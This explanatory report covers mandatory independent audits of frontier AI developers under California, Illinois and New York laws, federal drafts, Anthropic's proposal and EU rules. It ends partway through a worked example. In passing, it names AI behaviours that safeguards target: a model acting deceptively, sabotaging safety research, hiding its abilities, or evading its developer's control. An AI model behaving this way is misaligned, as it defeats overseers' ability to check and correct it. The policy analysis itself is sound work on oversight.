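# Independent third-party auditing as a way to verify compliance with AI law

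## What an independent AI audit is and why legislators want one

In an independent audit of an AI developer, an outsider compares evidence about the company's systems and practices with stated criteria and reports a conclusion. Accountants have long examined company finances this way, and the food, aviation and consumer-product industries also have outside examiners. The idea reached AI law because California, followed by New York and Illinois, began requiring the companies that train the most capable AI models (frontier developers) to manage severe risks and publish how they do it. Regulators can rarely see from outside a company whether it does what it says.

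### A duty that outsiders cannot check

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. According to Fortune (2026), it requires large developers with annual revenue of $500 million or more to publish a safety framework stating how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. Each company writes its own framework, must comply with it, and may not make misleading statements about its compliance.

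Within six weeks, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without required safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI's chief executive called the model the company's first to reach the "high" risk level for cybersecurity. The Midas Project read OpenAI's framework as requiring special safeguards at that level against a model that acts deceptively, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only when high cyber risk came together with long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently over extended periods. Citing proxy tests and the judgment of internal experts, the company said the model lacked that ability, but it conceded that it had no definitive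 way to measure it. The state Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

An outsider can read the framework and the safety report that came with the model, but cannot read the internal experts' deliberations or find out when OpenAI settled on the narrower reading. A company has a fair claim to have followed its framework if it resolved an unclear clause in writing before deciding on a release, and a much weaker one if it discovered the ambiguity afterwards. Dated minutes would largely settle which of these happened.

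### What makes it an audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of what an independent AI audit should be. It defines frontier AI auditing as "rigorous third-party verification" of developers' claims about safety and security, together with an evaluation of their systems and practices against relevant standards. Both require deep but secure access to non-public information. "Third-party" means that the auditor is not part of the audited company (the auditee) or any of its customers or business partners. The audit covers the whole organisation, including models that the company uses only internally, because a model can cause harm even if it is never sold. By this standard, there was very little frontier AI auditing at the end of 2025. The paper proposes four levels of assurance and counts one early case, a review by the evaluation group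 METR of an Anthropic risk report, as meeting the lowest level.

California has since written a narrower definition into law. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), the law defines an audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. An internal control is a procedure such as a required sign-off. The difference between the two definitions matters because a company with excellent procedures for complying with a weak framework would pass an audit of its controls, even though its models might still be dangerous.

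People often use "audit" interchangeably with several neighbouring words, as Bogen (2025), in *Assessing AI*, complains. The Codex dispute helps to separate them.

| Activity | Who does it | Question about GPT-5.3-Codex | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Anyone with access to the model | How long can it work without human help? | A measurement |
| Red-teaming | Testers who act as adversaries | Can we provoke it into deception or sabotage? | Examples of failure, if the testers find any |
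| Internal review | The company's own staff | Are we ready to release it? | A decision |
| Certification | A body that issues certificates | Does it meet a fixed standard? | A certificate |
| Government inspection | Officials with legal powers | Did the company break the law? | Findings that can lead to a penalty |
| Third-party audit | An independent outsider | Did the company follow its framework, and does the evidence bear out its account? | A reasoned report that others can rely on |

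Auditing, evaluation and red-teaming can overlap. An auditor will often use an evaluation as evidence, and in this case could hardly avoid it, since OpenAI's defence depends on how autonomous the model is. But someone must still compare the measurement with what the framework says to judge whether the company complied. Bogen points out that red-teaming for unforeseen harms calls for a broad range of testers with few restrictions, whereas a test of one safeguard may go better with specialists and a fixed protocol. Neither exercise would show whether the company had promised the safeguard in the first place.

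Internal reviewers usually have the best access and the least independence. Bogen treats independence as a matter of degree and does not dismiss less independent work, which leaves records that others can examine later. A certificate can become outdated because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion about a frontier system can become misleading within days or weeks.

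### The argument for auditing

The case for bringing in an outsider rests on five claims:

1. The evidence that would show whether a developer followed its framework is inside the company.
2. Much of that evidence is rightly confidential.
3. Reading it takes expertise.
4. The company has an interest in the verdict.
5. The state lacks the staff to look for itself.

Each of these five claims needs qualification, but if they all hold, the natural remedy is an independent expert who can see the evidence, keep confidential details private and tell everyone else what the evidence shows.

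Only some of the evidence is inside the company. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, cite a 2024 index in which major developers scored on average 47% for transparency about risks and 31% for transparency about how they mitigate them. SB 53 has since forced companies to disclose more, so these scores are probably out of date. Anyone with an account can also observe how a released model behaves. Bommasani and colleagues note that thousands of people are willing to test models, far more than any company employs and from more varied backgrounds, although companies' terms of service often forbid the research. A developer may also not know about a risk, in which case searching its files won't reveal it. But only an insider or an auditor can see who approved a release, which safeguards were running, which test results were left out of the published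 report, and what the company's unreleased models are doing. An audit therefore does not replace open research, because a small team under a confidentiality agreement has the independence that Bommasani and colleagues value in third-party testing, but not the scale or diversity.

There are good reasons to keep some information confidential. Brundage and colleagues cite details of how a model might assist with biological or chemical weapons, and details that would help attackers get around safeguards. But companies claim confidentiality more broadly than these reasons justify. Bommasani and colleagues argue that the industry could disclose much more with little or no competitive harm or extra work, because competitors already know some of the information and companies already produce much of it for internal use. A legislature that orders audits should not accept them as a substitute for disclosure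 that would not burden companies.

The expertise an auditor needs depends on the question. Anyone can check whether a sign-off came before a release, but judging whether a set of proxy tests shows a lack of long-range autonomy takes a specialist, and even a specialist may be unable to tell. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), an explainer from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to. An auditor in that position can still report that the company's confidence goes beyond its evidence, which is useful but leaves the question of autonomy unsettled.

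The claim that a company has an interest in the verdict is the hardest of the five to dispute. A developer is trying to build more capable models and release them quickly while also judging whether they are too dangerous to release. Brundage and colleagues write that this puts pressure on safety teams to narrow their questions or approve a release early, and that close-knit groups tend to suppress their own doubts. A company has every reason to avoid a disaster that would ruin it, but most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people, while the company bears the commercial cost of a delay at once. An auditor whom the company selects and pays has a similar conflict of interest, so this argument supports an outside verdict only if the auditor's income does not depend on the verdict.

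### Could the state do it instead?

The claim about staffing is more important than it seems. If the state could hire the people it needs, it could send its own inspectors, and the case for private auditors would be much weaker.

In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on a federal framework that OpenAI had proposed, Khan (2026) makes the case for government assessors over private ones. Governments turn to private assessors when officials have too much work to do themselves. For example, FedRAMP, the programme through which US federal agencies approve cloud services, relies on accredited private firms. But there are only about five frontier developers. At that scale, Khan argues, government assessors could be faster to set up than a certified private profession that hardly exists yet. They would also be easier to keep independent, because they would take no money from the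 companies they assess, and they would be close to the classified intelligence on cyberattacks and weapons that some of the questions require. There is some evidence that officials can do such work. Brundage and colleagues report that the British and American government testing bodies, the AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found safety problems before release that developers then fixed.

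Brundage and colleagues reply that most governments struggle to recruit and keep skilled people and to keep up with the technology. Khan concedes much of this. Special hiring rules can speed up recruitment without closing the pay gap with industry, and an agency that hires from the laboratories it inspects will have to guard against a revolving door. But private auditors need the same scarce people, and Khan doubts that a qualified pool of such auditors exists today. The shortage is therefore a reason to expect less of both government and private auditors. It favours private firms only to the extent that they can pay more, and a legislature could narrow that difference by spending more.

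A better reply is that even five companies can create a lot of auditing work. They can produce many model versions and internal deployments, each of which might need attention, and examining a whole organisation takes longer than testing one product. Khan accepts that if the volume of work grew in this way, a mix of public and private assessors would be reasonable.

Leaving audits to a government agency would also concentrate power. An agency that writes the rules, inspects the companies and punishes them has no outside check on its mistakes, and a government that buys frontier models has a stake in the outcome. Brundage and colleagues want private bodies to carry out the audits while public authorities set minimum standards, supervise the auditors and punish negligent ones, roughly as in financial auditing. Their proposal warrants some caution because its many authors include staff of METR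 and Apollo Research, which carry out this kind of assessment.

On balance, Khan's objection refutes the claim that the auditor has to be private, but it does not weaken the case for having someone outside the company look at the evidence. A well-funded national inspectorate might be the better choice for the five leading companies. However, a state legislature cannot order a federal agency to enforce state law, so it would have to build its own inspectorate.

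### Disclosure, whistleblowers and liability

Other remedies would avoid the expense of an audit. Public disclosure is the cheapest, and SB 53 already relies on it. But ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from an American advocacy group, predicted that without third-party verification the state would enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. The Codex dispute suggests that enforcement based on published documents also gives companies a reason to publish less. The Midas Project could make its complaint because OpenAI had published a fairly specific framework and then a safety report to compare with it. If both had been vaguer, there would have been nothing to compare. Redactions make this worse. Khan observes that under OpenAI's proposal the developer would write the framework and the report and decide what to withhold, and that an annual audit of compliance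 would not examine what the company had left out. Khan's remedy is to file an unredacted version with a regulator.

Employees can see things that outsiders cannot, and they have the expertise to interpret them. Bommasani and colleagues recommend protecting employees who speak up, but note that many existing whistleblower laws cover only violations of law, and that releasing a model in breach of the company's own safety policy may be legal. SB 53 narrows this gap for large developers by making their safety frameworks binding. More fundamentally, a regulator can conclude very little from employees' silence. If nobody at OpenAI has come forward about GPT-5.3-Codex, there may have been nothing to report, or the people who knew may have feared losing their jobs. An auditor who looks and finds no breach gives the public some evidence that the company complied.

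Liability deters companies through the threat of a lawsuit after harm occurs. That may be enough for most products, but Khan objects that damages paid after a biological attack or a loss of control over an AI system would not undo the event. Liability also does little about a company that ignored its framework but happened to cause no harm. Khan treats audits and disclosure as the means of detecting a breach and liability as the consequence of one. This seems right, because an audit report written before an accident would help a court decide whether the developer took reasonable care.

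### "Trust but verify" in California

Californian policy joins these tools under the phrase "trust but verify", which emerged after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. According to Lawfare, the bill would have imposed mandatory third-party audits, shutdown mechanisms and liability for catastrophic harm. Newsom then asked a group of researchers for advice, which they gave in the report by Bommasani and colleagues. In the report's view, developers know their technology best, so the law should draw on their knowledge and require them to publish it. Somebody independent must also be able to check what they publish.

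In *Trust but Verify*, a guide to putting SB 53 and similar laws into practice, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) write that policymakers who act early may lock in bad rules, while those who wait may leave the public exposed. They expect a law to produce the knowledge that later laws will need if it lets companies design their own safety practices, makes them disclose the evidence and gives public bodies the means to verify it. An early bill analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53*, recorded amendments, made on the researchers' advice, that would have required third-party assessments, but the final act left out the audit requirement. Singer and colleagues write that California still needs to strengthen its system of evaluation and assessment.

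The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection returned to the subject a year later in *SB 813* (2026), its analysis of a bill on standards for AI auditors. The committee describes independent auditing as a proposed way to turn legal requirements into "practical, verifiable oversight". It argues that independent evaluation can reveal risks that the public, regulators and even downstream users would otherwise miss, but only if auditors have expertise, independence, access and standards. In the Codex case, for its report to be worth much, the auditor would need the expertise to judge the proxy tests, enough independence to write a conclusion that OpenAI disliked, access to the internal experts' records, and a standard for deciding what counts as following an ambiguous framework.

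The analysis also notes that SB 53 and bills on health-care AI and companion chatbots had all lost their audit clauses in the legislature, and that by July 2026 California had not enacted any independent audit requirement for AI. In an opposition letter, business groups had objected that the supply of AI auditors was "virtually non-existent" and that auditors had no settled procedures or rules of professional conduct. The committee took this to mean that the obstacle was the lack of a framework for choosing and supervising auditors, not a lack of interest in audits. That is a generous reading of the letter, but the opponents' complaint was accurate, and the legislature began to address it.

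Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026 together with AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) describes the two bills as a framework for the organisations that will carry out the assessments. The registry must exist by 1 January 2029, and from that date only those registered may carry out the audits it covers. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both bills because it feared a separate Californian regime while national and international standards were still being developed. OpenAI supported them, although it had lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. When the company called for a stronger law in August 2026, an expert told Fortune that tougher rules might also hold back its competitors. A revenue threshold like the one in SB 53 protects small firms from that burden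 until they grow large enough to compete.

### The steps of an audit

Laws and auditors differ in the details, but a complete audit of a duty like the one in the Codex dispute would run in roughly this order:

1. A statute or contract sets the duty. Here it is to comply with the published framework.
2. The auditor, or a standards body, turns the duty into audit criteria, statements that someone can check. One might read: "Before releasing any model rated high for cybersecurity, the company put the listed safeguards in place."
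3. The company or a public authority appoints an auditor, after checking the auditor's competence and any conflicts of interest.
4. The auditor and the company agree which models, records and staff the audit will cover, and how the auditor will protect secrets.
5. The auditor gathers evidence and tests it by reading approval records, interviewing the people who signed them and, where necessary, running evaluations.
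6. The auditor compares the evidence with the criteria. The company may correct factual errors but has no say over the conclusion. A departure large enough to matter to those who rely on the report is a material deviation, a term that the Illinois act also uses.
7. The auditor reports. The company's board, and in some cases the regulator, receives the full text, and the public receives a summary.
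8. The company repairs what the auditor found, and the regulator decides whether to investigate further or seek a penalty. A major new model or a serious incident is a reason to begin again.

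## Which laws require an audit, and of what

A law can require an audit but leave almost all the details open. How much it demands depends on seven things: whom it covers, what the auditor examines, how often audits take place, who may perform them, what the auditor gets to see, who receives the report, and what happens if the company fails. A law can be strong on some of these and weak on others. Strict rules for auditors achieve little if the auditor checks only paperwork, and a thorough audit is of limited use to a regulator who receives a heavily redacted report.

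Illinois was the first American state to require audits of frontier AI developers. New York City requires employers to have automated hiring tools audited for bias, a rule that the law firm DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) overlooks when it calls the Illinois statute the only AI law in the country with a third-party audit requirement.

### Illinois: whom the law covers and when it starts

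Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The bill had been idle for about a year when the Senate revived it in early May, and it passed within about three weeks, by 52 votes to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*). Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed it (Zimmermann, 2026, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*). The Trump administration strongly opposes state laws that regulate AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

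The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies its audit requirement to "large frontier developers". A company qualifies if it has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning, and if it and its affiliates had combined gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. A developer that meets only the computing test must publish a basic report on each new model and report serious incidents, but needs no safety framework or auditor.

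The revenue test includes sales from all of a company's businesses, even those unrelated to AI. A conglomerate with a small AI division therefore qualifies once it trains a large enough model. A start-up that sells little does not qualify, even if it has raised billions from investors.

The law also covers a narrow set of harms. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must result from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. Illinois auditors have no mandate to examine biased decisions or a chatbot's effect on a troubled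 teenager.

Under its last section, the Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and only the duties to have a framework and to have an audit start in 2028. During 2027, developers must publish reports on new models, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with the state's emergency management agency. Law firms have published conflicting accounts of these dates. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* has both dates right, but Cooley gives 1 January 2028 as the day the law goes into effect. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the signing, also puts the reports on new models off until 2028, although the subsection that requires them sets no later date.

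The framework duty and the audit duty begin on the same day, and a company that crosses the threshold later gets 90 days before it needs an auditor. The statute requires developers to retain an auditor every year but sets no date by which the auditor must finish. The only deadline is for publication, which must happen within 30 days after the company receives the auditor's report. The first public report could therefore appear well into 2028 or later. Levi and colleagues suggest that companies hold a trial audit beforehand so they can find and fix problems before they appear in a public report.

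### What the Illinois auditor examines

Cooley and McDermott both describe an audit of compliance with the whole act. The statute is narrower. It orders an audit of compliance with "this Section", meaning section 10, which requires a large developer to:

- write, publish and follow a framework that describes its approach to ten topics, among them capability thresholds, safeguards, the security of unreleased models and the risks of using models internally;
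- review the framework every year, and publish any material change with a justification within 30 days;
- publish, with each new or substantially modified model, summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and of the part outside evaluators played in them;
- send the state a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule;
- make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with the framework;
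- redact published documents only where necessary, and describe what it has redacted and why.

The audit does not directly cover incident reports, whistleblower protection or the disclosure statement, because these come under other sections. However, the framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and the company must follow its framework. An auditor can therefore examine incident handling, but only against what the company has committed to do.

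Section 10 does not set a required level of safety. Akerman, another law firm, compares the act loosely to federal securities law, under which companies must make disclosures but the government does not judge the quality of the product. In a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, an Illinois auditor would have to interpret the ambiguous clause to decide whether OpenAI had followed its framework. The auditor could not fault the company for adopting a lenient framework, and the recommendations the act calls for concern only how to ensure compliance.

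The ban on misleading statements may lead auditors to go further than this, because they cannot tell whether a company has misdescribed a catastrophic risk without forming some view of the risk. The act excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so an auditor might check only that the company had grounds for what it said. An auditor could also test whether the statement itself is accurate. The text allows either approach, and the choice between them will probably matter more than any other to how useful an Illinois audit is.

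The auditor must also receive unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the act, and can therefore judge whether each redaction was necessary. This answers Khan's objection to the annual audit in OpenAI's federal proposal.

### Who may audit, and what the report must contain

Under Illinois's audit requirement, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and show competence, including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Illinois does not license or approve auditors. By contrast, California's AB 1405 and SB 813 regulate AI auditors but do not require frontier developers to hire one.

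The auditor is entitled to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit. The company may require the auditor to read them on its premises, and may restrict copying or note-taking. The act does not mention interviews with staff or tests on the models. An auditor who wants either must argue that it counts as "materials" or negotiate for it in the contract.

The resulting report must contain:

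- a description of whether the developer has substantially complied with section 10;
- any material deviations, with an explanation, the rationale for each and recommendations;
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the company has appointed senior people to carry out its duties and given them real authority;
- the names of those who took part in the audit;
- the auditor's procedures for managing conflicts of interest, and any conflicts that those people have;
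- the method, and the nature of the information the auditor reviewed;
- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results.

This list is fairly demanding, and it lets a reader see who did the work and what they examined, which many published AI evaluations do not. But the act does not define substantial compliance or material deviation, and DLA Piper notes that it does not define "internal controls" either. The first auditors will largely have to decide what these terms mean while under contract to the companies they audit.

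### Who sees the full report

The statute requires the developer to give the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General a redacted copy of the audit report, as McDermott reports. Another clause gives officials access to the report on request, but also "with redactions", so it seems to add little to the copy they already hold. Cooley writes that the developer must provide "the audit report" without mentioning redactions, so a reader could easily conclude that officials get the full text.

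The confusion has some basis in the act. Its section on public records exempts from freedom-of-information requests any unredacted audit report "in the possession of" the agency or the Attorney General, along with any of the auditor's working papers that they receive. The Illinois General Assembly evidently expected that the state might sometimes hold such documents. A company could hand them over voluntarily, or the Attorney General might obtain them in an investigation or a lawsuit. The developer must keep the unredacted report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterward, but the act creates no right to obtain it. DLA Piper reads the text the same way.

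This is a serious flaw because the Attorney General has to decide whether to investigate a company based on a report that the company itself has redacted. The permitted grounds for redaction include trade secrets, but the need to protect these from competitors is a poor reason to withhold them from a law-enforcement office. The act already shields unredacted reports from public requests, so the state could have received them without making them public.

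### Penalties, and the federal way out

Only the Attorney General can sue under the act, and the penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. A company violates the act if it makes a prohibited false statement or fails to publish or send a required document, have the audit done, report a critical safety incident, or follow its own framework. An unfavourable audit is not itself a violation, but it may show the Attorney General that the company departed from its framework, which is. The act sets no penalty for a careless auditor.

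A developer may instead declare that it will comply with a federal law or guidance document that the state has designated as equivalent. To qualify, the federal rules must require independent audits of catastrophic risk assessments and incident reporting, on terms at least substantially equivalent to those in Illinois. This condition is odd because the Illinois audit does not cover the act's incident-reporting section. A developer that takes this route and fails to meet the federal standard also violates the Illinois act.

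### How California's bills lost their audits

California came close to being the first to require audits. An earlier version of SB 53 would have made large developers hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2030, to check whether they followed their own safety protocols. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, auditors would have had access to any materials reasonably necessary, and the results would have gone to the Attorney General. Legislators deleted the requirement in the weeks before the bill passed in September 2025.

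In its analysis from that month, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that the changes were made "to address opposition concerns" and listed the audit clause first among many concessions. The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million, the revenue threshold rose from $100 million to $500 million, and contractors lost their whistleblower protection. According to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, enforcement now rested more on trust than on verification, since catching a company that broke its safety commitments would depend almost entirely on an insider speaking up. Excluding contractors also left fewer insiders protected.

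SB 243, a law on companion chatbots, also lost its audit requirement, in amendments of 4 September 2025 that left operators to report on themselves. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243* describes a version that would have required operators to submit their platforms to regular independent audits and publish a free summary of the results. The advocacy group Tech Oversight withdrew its support after the amendments, and its *SB 243 Remove Support* (2025) lists the loss of the audits as one of four changes it could not accept.

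California's SB 503, on bias in health-care AI, also lost its audit clause, and the governor vetoed AB 1064, which would have kept certain chatbots away from children. Legislators were still considering audits after these defeats. In July 2026 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection counted three pending bills that included them. AB 1018 would apply audits to automated systems that help make consequential decisions about people. AB 2023 and SB 1119, both on chatbots, would require yearly audits under professional standards set by the Attorney General, who could pass specified findings to public prosecutors. On 7 December 2026 the press reported another Californian proposal, the ASSURE Act.

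The chatbot bills deal with who receives the audit report better than Illinois's law does. They also suggest that audit clauses have been easy to remove late in negotiations because audits are costly to the company and their benefit is hard to see until something goes wrong. Illinois kept its audit clause partly because the largest developers had by then decided to support the bill.

### What New York leaves out

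New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as the Illinois law, and resembles it in most respects. Developers must publish and follow a framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours, and repeat violations can cost up to $3 million. But Cooley notes that the act does not require an audit, and DLA Piper says it also lacks the whistleblower protections in the California and Illinois laws.

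California's law does not require an audit, but it gives employees a protected way to report a breach. New York's act provides for neither, so officials who enforce it will rely mainly on what companies file, and anyone who contradicts a company will rely mainly on general employment law for protection. Akerman concludes that neither state yet has a clear mechanism for verifying that a developer follows its framework. However, a company subject to all three laws will publish its Illinois audit summary online, where officials in New York and California can read it. If the company uses one framework nationwide, the Illinois auditor will in effect be checking it for the other states too.

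### Proposals in Congress

The federal proposal closest to the Illinois model is the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft released in June 2026 by Republican Representative Jay Obernolte and Democratic Representative Lori Trahan. Under the draft, a federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies qualified to assess AI developers. Large frontier developers would have to retain a licensed IVO twice a year, according to a summary by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

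The draft goes further than the Illinois law in nearly every respect. The IVO would verify compliance and also assess whether the company's framework, governance and handling of detected risks were adequate. A company that fully followed its framework could therefore still fail if the framework was weak. Developers would have to give the IVO access to personnel and records as well as unredacted documents. The center would receive the results and could refer a case to the Attorney General. It could also suspend or revoke the licence of an IVO that broke the rules.

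Judging adequacy gives the auditor much more power, so the draft's licensing system is sensible. But someone must also decide what counts as an adequate framework. The center would write standards of practice for IVOs, but if those standards left the substance of frameworks mostly open, private firms would end up setting safety policy case by case. Virginia's SB 384 instead directs state officials to evaluate whether an IVO system is feasible and what effects it would have.

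By early December 2026, attention in Congress had turned to bills that would give the government a larger role. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), an article in Transformer, compares three of them, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would do this without binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for certain harms their models cause to third parties.

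The SAFE AI draft is close to what Khan recommends, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start. None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, so the Illinois audit would continue if any of them passed.

### Anthropic's framework for independent evaluation

Anthropic published a proposal in June 2026, addressed mainly to the federal government (Anthropic, 2026). It would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold, and that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The spending test would cover well-funded start-ups that Illinois does not.

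Its outside reviewer has a different task from the Illinois auditor. At least every six months, a developer would publish a risk report on four dangers: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse. A qualified independent evaluator would then publish a review assessing whether the report's information was adequate, its analysis rigorous and its redactions appropriate. The evaluator would also state whether it disagreed with the developer's main claims, especially about the level of risk. It would see the unredacted report, use the developer's most capable models and ask the developer questions. Evaluators would have to protect confidential information but would otherwise be largely free to publish what they liked, including complaints about how the developer had treated them.

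Under Anthropic's plan, an outsider would check the company's risk assessment, which addresses most people's main question, whether the models are dangerous. But the company would certify its own compliance with its safety framework once a year, subject to penalties for material misrepresentation, and no outsider would have to check the compliance record. Illinois roughly reverses this, requiring an outside check of compliance but not of the risk assessment. An evaluator concerned with the level of risk might never notice that a developer had skipped a promised safeguard on a model that turned out to be harmless. A good mandate would require outside checks of both risk and compliance.

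The proposal is more detailed than the Illinois act on what it calls "evaluator shopping", in which companies look for the least demanding evaluator. A government agency could rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their public reasoning, and assign highly rated ones to developers at random, particularly when the stakes are high. Anthropic also suggests a common industry fund to pay evaluators. The proposal offers legislators a choice of remedies for failures, from fines to a ban on deploying further models until the developer corrects the violation. An agency could act if the review found a significant risk of catastrophe, or if the evaluator had too little time or access to do the job properly. The second ground would give companies a more direct reason to cooperate than the Illinois act does.

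Anthropic would be subject to these rules and has an interest in rules it already nearly meets. The framework still shows what a leading developer says it could accept, and it makes it harder for competitors to maintain the standard objection that outside review is unworkable.

### The European Union: who needs an outside body

The EU AI Act relies on conformity assessment, a check that a high-risk system meets the act's requirements before it goes on the market. For most high-risk systems, Article 43 lets the provider do this check itself, so Cooley overstates the similarity when it presents conformity assessment as part of the same movement towards verifiable compliance as the Illinois audit.

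The act's list of stand-alone high-risk uses includes education, hiring, credit, critical infrastructure, law enforcement, migration and the courts. For all of these, the provider assesses its own system and draws up a declaration, without needing an outside assessment. But the provider of a biometric system, such as one that identifies people at a distance or infers their emotions, may assess its own system only if it has fully applied harmonised European standards or common specifications set by the Commission. If these do not exist, or the provider has applied only part of them, the system must be assessed by a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has approved for such work.

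Products already covered by their own safety laws, such as medical devices and lifts, follow the procedure in those laws. If that procedure requires a notified body, the same body examines the AI as part of the product.

When a notified body takes part, it works much like an auditor. It examines the provider's quality management system and technical documentation, and has access to the training and testing data. If other checks fail, it can ask for access to the model. A certificate for a stand-alone system lasts at most four years, and a substantial modification requires a new assessment. The body also audits the provider periodically between assessments. A provider cannot lawfully sell the system without the certificate, which is a stronger sanction than a fine of $1 million, though it applies to a small share of high-risk systems.

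Under the original act, the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems were to apply from 2 August 2026 and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027. The Digital Omnibus, an amending package that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, postpones these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

General-purpose models, the kind that frontier developers build, have been subject to separate rules since 2 August 2025. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. Most developers rely on the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), a voluntary document that shows one way to comply. Transformer reported that most frontier companies other than Meta had signed it by September 2025.

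Signatories agree to have qualified independent external evaluators, as well as their own staff, test models that pose systemic risk. The code allows two exceptions. A company can skip external evaluation if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. It can also proceed without external evaluators if it has searched early and openly, found none that qualify, and takes the added uncertainty into account. The second exception reflects the shortage of evaluators, but it gives companies an incentive to set their requirements high and search half-heartedly.

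These evaluators test models but do not audit whether the company has kept its commitments. The Commission's AI Office is responsible for that, and it can request documents and, under the act, appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. The EU's Digital Services Act requires independent compliance audits of the largest online platforms, but the EU has not extended this requirement to developers of general-purpose models.

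### The mandates compared

| | Illinois SB 315 | Great American AI Act draft | Anthropic's framework | EU AI Act: biometric systems without full standards | EU general-purpose code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Law; audits from 1 January 2028 | Discussion draft, June 2026 | Company proposal, June 2026 | Law; 2 December 2027 under the Digital Omnibus | Voluntary code; underlying duties apply since August 2025 |
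| Whom it covers | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million revenue | Large frontier developers | Developers above 10²⁵ operations with $500 million AI revenue or $1 billion research spending | Providers of the system | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk |
| What the outsider examines | Compliance with section 10; internal controls | Compliance, and adequacy of the framework and governance | The company's risk report and its models | Quality management and technical documentation | The model's systemic risks |
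| How often | Every year | Twice a year | Regularly; new risk report at least every six months | Before sale, after substantial changes, and periodically | For each model, with two exceptions |
| Who does the work | Third party that the developer chooses | Federally licensed IVO | Qualified independent evaluator | Notified body | Qualified external evaluators |
| Access | Materials "reasonably necessary" | Unredacted materials, personnel and records | Unredacted reports, best models, answers to questions | Documentation and data; the model as a last resort | Access sufficient to test the model |
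| Who receives the findings | State and public, both with redactions | Federal center | Public | Provider and authorities | AI Office |
| On failure | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation | Referral to the Attorney General | Fines or limits on deployment, among other options | No certificate, so no lawful sale | Commission can enforce the underlying duties with fines |

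## Turning a legal duty into something an auditor can check

Auditors cannot test most of the duties in the Illinois act as written. Someone must first turn each duty into criteria that can be checked, and in Illinois this will mostly be the auditor. The choices made at this stage can decide whether a company passes.

### Six steps from statute to test

The duty to review risks before releasing a model is a useful example because California and Illinois word it identically. SB 53 requires a developer's framework to describe how the developer reviews its risk assessments and checks that its mitigations are adequate when deciding whether to release a frontier model or use it "extensively internally". Suppose Calder, an invented developer, has published this promise: "The Safety Committee will review the risk assessment and the adequacy of mitigations before we deploy a frontier model or give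 more than 200 employees access to it."

1. Isolate the duty. Neither state directly orders a review before release. A developer must publish a framework describing its approach to the review, and must then comply with that framework. A company can fail at either point. Its framework may leave out internal use, or its committee may never meet.
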